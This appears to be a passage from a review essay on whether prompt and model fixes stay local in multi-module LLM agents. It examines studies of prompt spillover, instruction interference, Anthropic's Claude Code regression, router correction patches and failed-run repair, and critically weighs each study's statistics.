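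Some fixes made captions worse. For one picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote a worse caption, about a person. Correcting only the activity words left 57.1% of captions satisfactory, slightly fewer than with no fix. The difference of seven images in a thousand could easily be chance, but even perfect corrections to these words clearly brought no overall gain. Nushi and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which couldn't always form a sensible sentence from the right verbs.

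### The case for better modules

In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) present LLMSelector, a method for choosing the best model for each module in a system that combines several language model calls. Ten models and six modules give a million combinations, so the method assumes monotonicity, meaning that the system never gets worse when a module gets better at its own job. It also assumes that the ranking of models for one module does not depend on which models the other modules use, and that a better model in one module does not make any other module worse. The last condition is roughly a mathematical statement of the belief that fixes stay local. If all these assumptions hold, a team can build the best system by choosing the best model for each module separately. Chen and colleagues concede that the last two do not always hold.

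LLMSelector beat the best single model on all six tasks tested. The gain was 5 to 11 points on four tasks, and 56 and 70 points on the two that involve looking things up in a table. These results suggest that module performance is a good guide for building systems. They don't measure how often a better module makes a system worse. Measuring that would require changing one module at a time and counting how often the system's performance drops. LLMSelector's score for a module can also include a share of the whole system's score, so the method doesn't have to rely on monotonicity alone.

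The 70-point gain came from an artificial task in which one module finds an entry in a table and another solves the arithmetic problem it contains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the entry but got the arithmetic wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arithmetic perfectly but often picked the wrong entry. Using Claude for the lookup and Gemini for the arithmetic scored 100%. Starting from GPT-4o mini in both modules, however, changing only one module never raised the score. It didn't lower the score either, so monotonicity held, but a team that tested its fixes one at a time would have rejected two changes that work well together.

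Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, came closer to a direct test. Their agent has four modules (planning, reasoning, action and reflection), which all run on a small model, Llama 3 8B, by default. They tested all 16 combinations of modules with and without a replacement model, then calculated each module's Shapley value, which is the average change in the agent's score when that module gets the new model, taken over the possible states of the other modules. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the new model, only 4 of the 28 values (four modules on seven kinds of task) were negative, each by less than one percentage point.

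On 250 algebra problems, however, the agent solved 21.6% with the small model in every module and 18.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the planner. The paper describes this drop as an improvement. The difference is eight problems and could be chance. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the action module as well, the agent solved 63.2%, so a better planner may help little until another module can carry out its plans.

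Ticket ordering showed a much larger loss, averaging 27.5 points, when the action module used Llama 3 70B, a larger model from the same family as the default. This need not contradict Chen and colleagues, whose assumption is about how well a module does its own job, since the larger model may have been worse at that job. But if any loss can be explained this way, the assumption is impossible to refute. Checking it requires a separate test for each module, which Wu and colleagues include in their definition.

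Other studies also find that upgrades tend to help, though by very different amounts. *IF-MAP* (2026) reports on upgrading single agents in six workflows, with five replacement models. Upgrading the agent its method ranked highest improved results by 1.86 to 2.05 times as much as upgrading one at random. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies the size of the sub-agents that work for an orchestrator, the model that plans and delegates. When a small orchestrator worked without explicit reasoning, larger sub-agents raised accuracy on GAIA, a test of tool use, from 7.9% to 13.3%. When the orchestrator reasoned before acting, the same upgrade raised accuracy only from 23.0% to 23.6%. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) covers 260 configurations and finds that more capable models do better in all the designs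 it compares, but it doesn't isolate the effect of upgrading one module.

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, train a scoring model for each component to predict which of two outputs will lead to a better final result, rather than assuming that a locally better output helps the system. The training examples come from running the rest of the system on both outputs. Whenever a component changes, they update the scoring models, because the same output may now have a different effect downstream. Across five systems, the scoring models picked the more helpful output 78% of the time. GPT-4o, given 20 examples and asked to judge, did so 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4o may have been unable to tell good outputs from bad ones, or the outputs that looked better may not have been the ones that helped. Either would be a problem for a team that approves fixes by reading one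 module's output.

*Optimas* also accepts a change only if it raises the whole system's score on a small validation set. That would catch many changes that improve one component but make the system worse. But the score covers only the system's main task, so a fix could pass this check and still change how the agent treats a customer or what it writes to memory.

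## Does editing one part of a prompt change what the other parts do?

Prompt modules in a shared context window lack even the separation that models in a chain have, so editing one module may change how the model applies another. Tool descriptions usually sit in the same window, so editing them carries the same risk. Experiments are needed to determine how often such changes occur and how large they are.

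### What a heading can do

A model may have learned to treat a heading as a boundary between two prompt modules, but attention can still cross it. The shop relies on this, because a reply about a refund should be both correct and friendly, and the model must use both prompts at once to write one. Lin and Liu ask whether model providers could store segments of a prompt separately and restrict attention between them, but leave the question open. Blocking that attention completely would keep the tone prompt from affecting refund decisions, but would also keep it from affecting how the model words them.

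The lack of a barrier makes spillover possible but doesn't prove that it occurs. Lin and Liu give some reasons to expect it. In earlier experiments, models retrieved a fact less accurately as interfering text built up, even when the fact stood right before the question. In others, changing the format without changing the meaning shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Any particular combination of modules is also unlikely to have appeared in the model's training. Given these reasons, Lin and Liu tested for spillover in an agent.

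"Do Behavioral Fixes Stay Local in Decomposed LLM Agent Systems?" tests for what it calls compositional behavioral leakage. This occurs when an edit to one prompt module unintentionally shifts the average score for a behavior that another module governs, and the confidence interval for the shift excludes zero. Leakage needs no attacker, unlike prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model reads. Because the definition depends on whether a shift is detected, not on its size, a trivial shift would qualify with enough test cases, and a serious one could be missed with too few.

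### The job-evaluation experiment

*Do Behavioral Fixes Stay Local in Decomposed LLM Agent Systems?* tests career-ops, an open-source agent that helps people look for work. Its rules are in 18 text files. One module scores job descriptions from 1 to 5 on several dimensions, including how well the candidate's background matches the job. Another file holds rules that the modules share, including a table of role types, or archetypes, with the keywords that identify each one.

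Lin and Liu scored 12 job descriptions three times under each of four conditions, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 144 trials.

| Change to the prompt | Average match score | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | | |
| Added an unrelated 200-line module for evaluating recipes | 2.69 | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| Added a "Professional Chef" archetype to the shared rules | 2.89 | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
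| Changed heading levels, markers and section order | 2.64 | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

The chef entry came with a note on evaluating culinary jobs. None of the 12 jobs involved cooking, so the entry should have made no difference, but the match score rose for eight of them. The effect was medium (Cohen's d = 0.63). The other two changes had no detectable effect, and the agent's final recommendation did not change for any job under any condition.

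Lin and Liu point out that a team that checks only recommendations would miss such a shift, and they warn that it compounds over thousands of decisions. But a steady shift doesn't compound by itself. If every score rose by 0.17, the ranking of the jobs would stay the same and only jobs just below a cutoff would cross it. An uneven shift could do more damage by reordering the jobs.

### How far the experiment supports the claim

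The effect depends on very few changed scores. The individual shifts can be worked out from the published averages and effect sizes by assuming whole-number scores, which fit those figures. The total over 36 evaluations rose from 98 points to 104. Eight jobs gained one point each over their three runs, two lost one point each, and two stayed the same. If the edit had no effect and each shift was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

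Lin and Liu computed their intervals by resampling the 12 jobs, which tends to make intervals too narrow with so few cases. Student's t gives an interval from just below zero to +0.34. They also planned a second set of tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, but report no results from them. They did name the match score as the main outcome beforehand, so they did not pick it from several dimensions after seeing which had changed.

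A bigger problem is that the measured score may have depended on the edited text from the start. Lin and Liu chose the match score because it is the dimension "most directly downstream" of the archetype table, which the agent is supposed to consult when it evaluates a job. A chef entry that matches no job would do nothing in ordinary code, so the shift, if real, is still spillover. But it resembles a shop adding an exception for gift cards to its refund policy and then finding that its decisions about shoe refunds change. It is weaker evidence that editing a tone prompt can change refund decisions. Lin and Liu predict that dimensions close in meaning to the edited module should shift more than distant ones. Testing this would help tell the two cases apart, but it would require results for the other dimensions, and the paper covers only the match score.

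The recipe module is a better test of whether unrelated modules interfere, and the agent's scores barely changed there, which is some evidence for locality. The addition counts as local with a tolerance of 0.2 points, because the whole interval lies within those limits, but the result is inconclusive with a tolerance of 0.1. The experiment also doesn't rule out a fall as large as the rise that followed the chef entry.

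A second workshop version, which Lin and Liu present as a benchmark, reports the same 144 trials of the same agent with the same numbers, so it is not a replication. In its abstract, they make a stronger claim about the cause, attributing the interference to "coverage-bounded composition", the idea that models combine things reliably only when their training covered similar combinations. But recipes and job evaluation are also an unusual combination, and adding the recipe module had no detectable effect. No independent replication seems to have appeared, so the finding comes from one agent running on one model.

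### The length limit in Claude Code

In April 2026, an edit to the prompt of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had larger consequences. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how engineers prepared the agent for Claude Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to write more than its predecessor. Among other measures, they added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the change with the new model on April 16.

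Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March. While investigating, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did (ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. In one evaluation, they linked a line to a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed that line on April 20.

The engineers wanted shorter text and also got worse code, so this is a case of spillover. But the missing barrier between prompt modules may not be the cause. Anthropic says the same verbosity makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems. What a model writes between tool calls normally stays in its context window, so a model that writes less there has less to work from later. Ordinary code that cut the text to 25 words might have done just as much harm. In this respect, the line was more like a change to an upstream module than a stray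 chef entry, because it changed the earlier text that the model used as input.

Anthropic also writes that the line hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which suggests a feature interaction, but the post doesn't identify the other changes. Removing one line at a time can miss such combinations, because if either of two lines is enough to cause the harm, removing only one leaves the harm in place.

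The engineers wrote the edit to curb a habit of Opus 4.7, but it was also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic lists all three as affected. The company has since added guidance that engineers should restrict a model-specific change to the model it is meant for.

The post gives the 3% figure without the number of tasks, a confidence interval, or the number of evaluations that showed no drop. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The users' complaints add little evidence, because the line was in use for only four days and most of the trouble came earlier. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites a Reddit user who reported that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after the reversal, and that a script to counteract them improved the results. InfoQ treats this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis,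 but the script targeted five failings at once, and the words the user quoted, "short and concise", are not from the line Anthropic said it had removed.

Two earlier changes account for the rest of the complaints. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster, and it restored the old setting on April 7. On March 26, it introduced code that was supposed to delete a session's old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, to save money when the user came back. Because of a bug, the code kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw an agent that was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from making successive calls cheaper, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

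The faulty code controlled what went into the context window, so clean code boundaries did not contain the fault. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One involved message queuing on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and, as a side effect, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

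### Instructions that compete for the same answer

Length limits can hurt a model's performance even when the model would have met them anyway. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, gave models problems in mathematics, question answering and programming, and kept only those that each model solved. From each correct answer they extracted five constraints that it already satisfied, such as its length, a keyword or its method. They then added these constraints to the problem and had the model solve it again.

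Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of its problems again, the best result among 21 models. GPT-4.1 mini solved 76.3% again overall and only 50.8% in programming, although it scored well on a standard test of following instructions. When the researchers tested the smaller models with one constraint at a time, length limits hurt performance most on average, narrowly ahead of keyword constraints. The models solved 77.2% of the problems again with a length limit and 85.0% with a constraint on structure.

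Part of this loss comes from keeping only problems that the model had already solved. A model that solved a problem by luck may fail the second time, and its score can't rise because the problems it failed were excluded. As a check, Qi and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems for six models, making them as long as the constrained versions without adding any constraints. The models solved 94.6% of these on average, against 89.4% with the constraints. The paper calls the 5.4-point loss without constraints negligible, but it is about half of the 10.6-point loss with them. Constraints therefore seem to lower these models' mathematics scores by around five points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3.3 points in mathematics with constraints, so the constraints themselves could have had almost no effect on its score.

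The researchers also measured attention while seven models worked on the mathematics problems. The models attended more to the constraints in failed attempts than in successful ones, and the gap widened toward the end of the answer. An added instruction may draw attention away from the task. But it could also be that models attend more to the constraints after they have already gone wrong, because the constraints are easier than the problem.

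Adding an instruction can also make a model stop following another one. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three models short rules for their answers, such as "valid JSON" (a data format), "at most 50 words" or "begin with 'Answer:'", and used programs to check whether the models followed them. Each model followed a single rule about 96% of the time. When given 20 rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

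Some of that fall occurs because some rules contradict each other. Anand and Chattaraj drew the rules at random from a pool of 22 and did not remove combinations that no answer could satisfy, such as at most 50 words and at least 150. The pool contains 15 such pairs, and a prompt with 20 of the 22 rules includes about 12 of them on average. The JSON rule is incompatible with nine others, so a model may break nine rules by obeying it but only one by ignoring it. In one example, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON and so failed four of the seven other rules.

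The tests of pairs are more informative about interference, and they closely follow the telephone engineers' definition of feature interaction. If a model follows one rule 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, it should follow both about 72% of the time if the rules don't affect each other. A much lower rate indicates a conflict. After excluding the impossible pairs, Anand and Chattaraj found conflicts in about 12% of the remaining 216. For example, the model never gave exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions in the same answer, although an answer could contain both. The 12% is uncertain because it falls outside the interval printed beside it (4.6% to 11.6%), and Anand and Chattaraj acknowledge that the count depends on the criterion for statistical significance. By any of these figures, most pairs showed no detected conflict.

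Some rules even helped each other. A rule to name sources worked better alongside a rule that required a particular section, apparently because the section provided a place for the citations. Which pairs conflict also depends on the model. The three models' rankings of the pairs correlated at only 0.23 to 0.28, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Anand and Chattaraj take this as evidence of a shared structure. There is some, but a team that tested its prompt on one of these models would learn little about where conflicts arise in another.

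Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) reach a similar view of the cause in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*. Models did worse as the number of instructions rose to ten, and the researchers found that growing conflict between the instructions was an important factor. They built a tool that scores this conflict, so that developers can estimate how much another instruction will reduce performance before adding it.

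Models are less likely to follow every rule in a prompt as the number of rules grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays when there were 10, in 24% when there were 40, and in none when there were 80. The other four models also fell to zero or nearly zero by 80. These rates would fall even if the rules didn't interfere with one another, because each added rule is another chance to fail. A model that follows each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 80 in only 45% of its essays.

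Five of the rules, however, were the same in every prompt: a word count, a first word, a closing sentence, a number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. Eliav notes that the collapse by 80 rules also appears in the scores for these five alone, though the paper doesn't give those scores. Sonnet 5 had followed all five in at least 94% of its essays when there were 10 rules, so the added rules must have disrupted the existing ones. Some of the added rules competed with the five directly. Most of the additions required or banned particular words, and an essay that has to include dozens of given words will have trouble keeping to a word count.

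Formatting mattered much less than the number of rules, which agrees with Lin and Liu's result for headings and section order. Four of the five models followed the rules about equally well whether they were written as plain text, prose or tables. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose compliance with 40 rules was 18 points lower for prose than for plain text. Many of the affected answers contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's private check of the rules.

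### Long instruction files that did little harm

Most of these experiments add rules about the same short answer, so the rules can easily conflict. A typical instruction file for a coding agent covers many subjects, only a few of which matter to a given task. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested such files in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. One rule told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". McMillan varied the text around this rule and counted how many functions began with the comment. Without an instruction file, the agent never wrote it.

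| Length of the file | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 25 lines | 60.0% |
| 100 lines | 65.2% |
| 250 lines | 67.7% |
| 500 lines | 64.0% |

Making the file twenty times as long did not make the agent follow the rule less often. Moving the rule from the top to the middle or the bottom had no detectable effect, and neither did adding a second file that contradicted the rule by prohibiting such comments inside functions. Compliance was 64.1% with the contradiction and 63.7% without it. McMillan also computed Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They favored no effect over an effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for the contradiction. This is evidence against an effect, whereas most null results show only that a study did not find one.

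These sessions ran on Sonnet 4.6, the model in Lin and Liu's experiment, and they support the result for the recipe module with far more data. The result may not hold for other rules, because the comment is trivial to write and little in the rest of the file could conflict with it. The study had only a 70% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of length, so it could easily have missed smaller effects. It also measured only one rule, and an addition that didn't affect compliance with that rule could still have changed the quality of the code.

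The task affected compliance much more than the file did. The agent added the comment to 71.3% of functions when it built a new dashboard but only 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell during a session, by about 5.6% on average for each further function, though the pattern varied a lot between tasks. If a team tests its agent on different tasks before and after an edit, or at different points in a session, it could easily mistake these differences for spillover.

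Smaller models may be less robust to general additions. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested generic rules of the kind developers add hoping to improve everything. Appending them to the user's prompt cut the number of answers in which Qwen 2.5 7B met the citation and content requirements from 26 of 30 to 9. This small, older model had the largest loss. A different kind of addition, a stricter description of the required output, made both models in the study better at extracting data.

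According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company later removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The software developer Simon Willison adds, from a conversation with the Claude Code team, that lists of prohibitions can make the latest models' results worse. Many of the removed lines may have had little effect on coding, or useful and harmful lines may have canceled out. The finding also covers only what the evaluations measured. Anthropic's evaluations had shown no regressions for the length limit either, until the engineers ran a broader set.

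## Is the module that causes the failure the right one to fix?

Yoon and Kim (2026) argue in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* that the module responsible for an agent's mistake can be a poor one to fix. Developers usually edit that module, and in a chain of separate model calls this ought to be fairly safe, because no module reads another's instructions. But in Yoon and Kim's experiment, the module that contributed most to the agent's failures was the worst place to put a correction, and correcting a module upstream of it worked better. They attribute this to later modules having adapted to the errors of earlier ones. If that is right, removing an error can disrupt modules that nobody edited.

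### The router experiment

Yoon and Kim's agent is a chain of four modules that all run on the same model. A query rewriter restates the customer's message as a clear request. A planner identifies the customer's intent and extracts details such as the order number. A router picks a tool and fills in its arguments, and a response generator writes the reply. The tasks come from the retail part of tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service requests such as exchanges and cancellations. Yoon and Kim used 500 tasks to diagnose the agent and 111 others to test fixes. They tested the full set of fixes with GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, and a smaller set with Qwen3-32B on 49 of the 111 test tasks.

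For every task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a reference output for each module. Gemini 2.5 Flash then acted as judge, comparing what the module produced with the reference and giving the fault a severity between 0 and 0.99. The failure index F combines the four severities:

F = −Σ log(1 − severityᵢ)

Suppose the planner has a severity of 0.5, the router has 0.9, and the other two modules are faultless. Then F = −log(0.5) − log(0.1) = 0.69 + 2.30 = 3.00. If both severities were 0.7, F would be only 2.41, so for the same total severity, the index is higher when one failure is severe than when both are moderate.

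To find out how much a module contributes to failure, Yoon and Kim replaced its output with the reference, reran the modules after it and measured how far F fell. This drop is the module's causal contribution:

ΔFᵢ = F − F(module *i* gives the reference output)

In the example, replacing the router's output removes its 2.30 from the index. If the reply is correct both before and after the replacement, the router's causal contribution is 2.30.

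The fix they tested was a correction patch. For each module, they drew the examples from the five diagnosis tasks on which it had done worst, and each example gave the input, the wrong output and the reference output. In one correction for the router, a customer wants a new shipping address, and the router has chosen the tool that changes the items in an order. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, whose average F on the test tasks was 3.687 before any patch:

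| Module | Causal contribution (diagnosis tasks) | Change in F after patching it (test tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | 0.357 | −0.191 |
| Planner | 0.817 | −0.043 |
| Router | 1.018 | +0.243 |
| Response generator | 0.589 | −0.024 |

A lower F is better, so the patch did harm only in the module that most needed fixing. The router also had the largest causal contribution with Llama 4 Scout (1.564), and with GPT-4o mini on 37 airline tasks (1.690), where Yoon and Kim did not try any fixes. The patches had these effects with the three models:

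| Model | Patch in the rewriter | Patch in the router |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.191 | +0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.659 | +0.683 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.402 | −0.013 |

Some of these differences could be chance. Yoon and Kim used the Holm correction, which raises p-values to allow for the number of tests. With GPT-4o mini, the harm from patching the router is still significant after correction (p = 0.036), as is the gap between patching the router and patching the rewriter (p = 0.008), but the benefit of patching the rewriter is not (p = 0.086). With Llama 4 Scout, the gap between the two patches is not significant before correction (p = 0.059) or after it (p = 0.177). With Qwen3-32B, the harm at the router and the gap both have uncorrected p-values below 0.001, small enough to remain significant after correction for a handful of tests. The experiment therefore supports not patching the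 router this way for two of the three models. It gives weaker support for patching the rewriter instead, because the paper doesn't mark the improvement there as significant for any model.

### The linguistic contract hypothesis

Yoon and Kim suggest that each module implicitly adapts to the characteristic errors of the module before it, an explanation they call the linguistic contract. For instance, the response generator has adapted to a router that gives items by name when the tool needs a catalog number. Correcting the router disrupts this adaptation, whereas correcting the rewriter improves the input to the whole chain without disrupting it.

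This resembles the canceling errors in the delivery forecasts above, where correcting one model exposed another's mistake. But those models had learned from data, and it is less obvious how a response generator running on an off-the-shelf model would adapt to its router. Its prompt may have been written to suit the router's typical output, or the model may be good at making sense of flawed input. In the second case, input with fewer flaws should cause no trouble.

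To measure adaptation, Yoon and Kim gave the router reference inputs from the modules before it and compared two runs, one where the router produced a new output from these cleaner inputs and one where they kept its original output. They counted the router as a compensator on a task if the new output lowered F by more than 0.05. It was a compensator on 98.2% of tasks with GPT-4o mini, 96.0% with Qwen3-32B and 0% with Llama 4 Scout. The patch did harm with the two high-rate models and none with Llama 4 Scout, as the hypothesis predicts. But with only three models, the low-rate model would be the unharmed one a third of the time by chance, even if the rates had nothing to do with the harm.

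It is also doubtful that the rate measures adaptation. A router that chooses better when it gets better input is working as intended, and the paper's appendix describes a compensator this way, as a module that "tracks upstream quality". Elsewhere the paper interprets a high rate as a sign that modules have adapted to errors, which is nearly the opposite. The appendix also reports a "compensation pattern" in cases it classifies as amplifiers, its term for modules whose new output makes F worse.

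The problem is clearer in the other modules' rates. With GPT-4o mini, the response generator was a compensator on 492 of the 500 tasks, slightly more than the router, but it is the last module, so nothing downstream could have adapted to it. The planner was a compensator on 454 tasks and has two modules after it, yet patching it did no harm. If cleaner input never helped Llama 4 Scout's router, it is hard to see why patching the rewriter raised the share of test tasks on which the agent chose the reference tool from 42.3% to 53.2%. The rate also comes from the same diagnosis runs, scored by the same judge, so it isn't independent evidence.

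Other fixes at the router test the hypothesis more directly. If the response generator depends on the router's usual errors, removing all of them should disrupt it most. But when Yoon and Kim supplied the router's reference output on the test tasks, F fell by 2.007 with GPT-4o mini and by 1.795 with Llama 4 Scout, the largest improvements in the study. They answer that this works only because it substitutes the output directly, but the response generator receives the corrected output either way, so their answer does not support the hypothesis. Because the router's own severity drops to zero, the fall in F could hide a little damage to the replies, but that damage can't have been large enough to outweigh the benefit of a correct tool call.

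Yoon and Kim also had GPT-5 rewrite the router's instructions, which changed F by −0.014, and ran the router on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made no clear difference. Both changes should have altered the router's errors too. They conclude that only correction patches do harm, but if a broken contract caused the harm, it should not matter how the router's output was changed.

### Did the router simply get worse?

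A simpler explanation is that the five examples made the router worse at choosing tools. In that case, the fix failed at its own target, and the result would provide little evidence about whether successful fixes affect other modules.

The best evidence comes from checking whether the first tool the agent calls has the same name as the reference tool. This check needs no judge, and it measures the router's own job, which is choosing the tool. With GPT-4o mini, the patch reduced matches from 42 tasks (37.8%) to 37 (33.3%). With Qwen3-32B, matches fell from 22 tasks (44.9%) to 12 (24.5%).

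The lost matches also explain much of the rise in F. On GPT-4o mini's test tasks, F was 2.81 higher on average when the tool didn't match, so five more mismatches in 111 tasks would add about 0.13 to the average, about half of the observed 0.243 rise. If the same gap holds for Qwen3-32B, ten more mismatches in 49 tasks would add 0.57 of its 0.683 rise. Part of this comes from the reply, which gets worse when the tool is wrong, but an error can pass down the chain without any adaptation. Much of the rest may come from badly formatted arguments, which the router also produces and which the paper names as the main kind of failure after the patch.

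The choice of examples could explain why the patch backfired. GPT-4o mini chose the same tool as the reference on 97.6% of the 500 diagnosis tasks, but all five corrections show the router choosing the wrong tool, because the method selects the most severe errors. The patch therefore gave the router five examples of a mistake it had rarely made, and may have pushed it away from choices that were usually right. Qwen3-32B received the same corrections, taken from GPT-4o mini's mistakes, and its performance dropped more. The test tasks were evidently very different, since the tool matched the reference on barely a third of them. Examples from tasks more like these might have worked better.

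Yoon and Kim did look at effects further down the chain. Before running the rewriter's patch, they predicted it would leave the planner's output almost unchanged, with a word similarity above 0.95. It was 0.886, so they dropped this strict version of the contract. The two patches changed the final replies by almost the same amount (similarities of 0.839 and 0.837), and they concluded that the direction of the change matters. The simpler explanation predicts this too, because a better request leads to better replies and a worse tool choice leads to worse ones. To separate the explanations, one could look only at tasks where the patched router made exactly the same call as before and tasks where it made a better one. If the replies got worse in the second group, the response generator would be the likely cause.

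The scores are least reliable for the router. Yoon and Kim had GPT-4o score 50 tasks again and compared the two judges using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.772 over all modules but only 0.128 for the router. They attribute the router's low alpha to little variation in its scores, most of which are near 0.95, and note that the judges agreed 80% of the time on whether the severity was at least 0.5. But the logarithm in F magnifies differences between high scores. Raising a severity from 0.70 to 0.95 adds 1.79 to F, so fifteen such changes in 111 tasks would produce all the harm found with GPT-4o mini. The tool matches also indicate harm, so it is unlikely to be only an artifact of the judge.

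F can also improve for reasons that a customer would never notice. With Qwen3-32B, patching the rewriter lowered F by 0.659 but left the share of matching tools at exactly 44.9%. F includes a measure of how closely the rewriter's text resembles the reference, and one of the corrections is for keeping the "#" in an order number. The patch may have made the rewriter's text more like Claude Sonnet 4.6's without helping the router. With the other two models, the tool matched on more tasks after the rewriter was patched (7 more for GPT-4o mini, 12 more for Llama 4 Scout), so the patch seems to have improved the agent's actions as well. Yoon and Kim also limited each task to one message and one reply. A real assistant could ask the customer a question or recover from a failed tool call, and either might reduce the effect of a bad patch.

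### Correcting the step that gets the blame

In Yoon and Kim's experiment, a correct output from the router helped a great deal, but a patch meant to produce correct outputs did not. Nushi and colleagues, using hand-corrected image captions, had also found that correcting one component's output usually helps. Several recent studies similarly take a failed agent run, change the step that seems to have caused the failure, and let the agent continue from there. This repairs one run without changing the modules, so it tests the diagnosis more than any lasting fix.

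In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs sub-agents such as a web browser. A model reads the log of a failed run and splits it into attempts, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, it guesses which step went wrong and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that step. The system then reruns the task three times from the edited step, keeping everything before it. The researchers counted a guess as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit but got no closer to the answer. If the agents mostly failed to carry out the edit, they counted the result as inconclusive.

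| Tasks | Edited attempts | Runs that succeeded | Guesses validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

The remaining guesses were partially validated, meaning the agents made progress but did not solve the task. On school mathematics problems, with a different agent framework, 49.0% of the edited runs succeeded.

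Many of the inconclusive cases came from editing the wrong module. In one, the orchestrator told the browser agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browser agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. Better instructions could not fix this. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, edits to the orchestrator solved three previously inconclusive cases. These failures needed a fix in the browser agent before a fix in the orchestrator could work.

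It is often unclear which module caused a failure. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 failures in which people had marked the responsible agent and step, and found 14 of the labels uncertain. Nine of those 14 runs contained several attempts, each with its own mistakes. In the other five, two agents both made mistakes, as when the orchestrator asked the browser agent to click a button that didn't exist and the browser agent clicked something unrelated. They also found that any one of several different edits could fix the same run. Such a failure has no single right place to fix, so a team could reasonably choose the module where an edit is least likely to affect anything else.

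### How much of the repair is luck?

An agent that failed once may succeed the next time without any help. Ma and colleagues compared their method with two ways of having a model criticize and revise its own answer, and neither rescued any of 26 failures. But this comparison doesn't measure how often a run would have succeeded if the agents had continued from the same step with no edit.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, supply much of the missing comparison. They collected 536 failures from three agent frameworks on web tasks, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their software records every model and tool response, so it can reproduce a run exactly up to a chosen step and then let the agents continue live. A judge looks for suspicious steps, such as an action that contradicts the plan, and the system adds an instruction to address that kind of problem.

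| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |
| Full rerun without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun after self-criticism | 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun after criticism by another agent | 3 | 3.73% |
| Intervention at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Intervention at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

Luck therefore explains some of the repairs, but far from all of them. It is still unclear whether the location or the advice made the difference, because the interventions at random steps came without any evidence about what had gone wrong. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the choice of step and the advice together. Giving the same advice at a different step would show how much the location matters, which a team needs to know when deciding which module to edit.

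Successful runs were just as unstable. The researchers reran 54 of them three times each with nothing changed. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed rerun. A team that fixes a module and then reruns such tasks once to check for regressions would see about half of them fail even if the fix had no effect on them. Some runs also succeed without finding the data they need. On a question about how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, one rerun never found the data but gave the accepted answer of 30%, with a note that the figure relied on general historical patterns.

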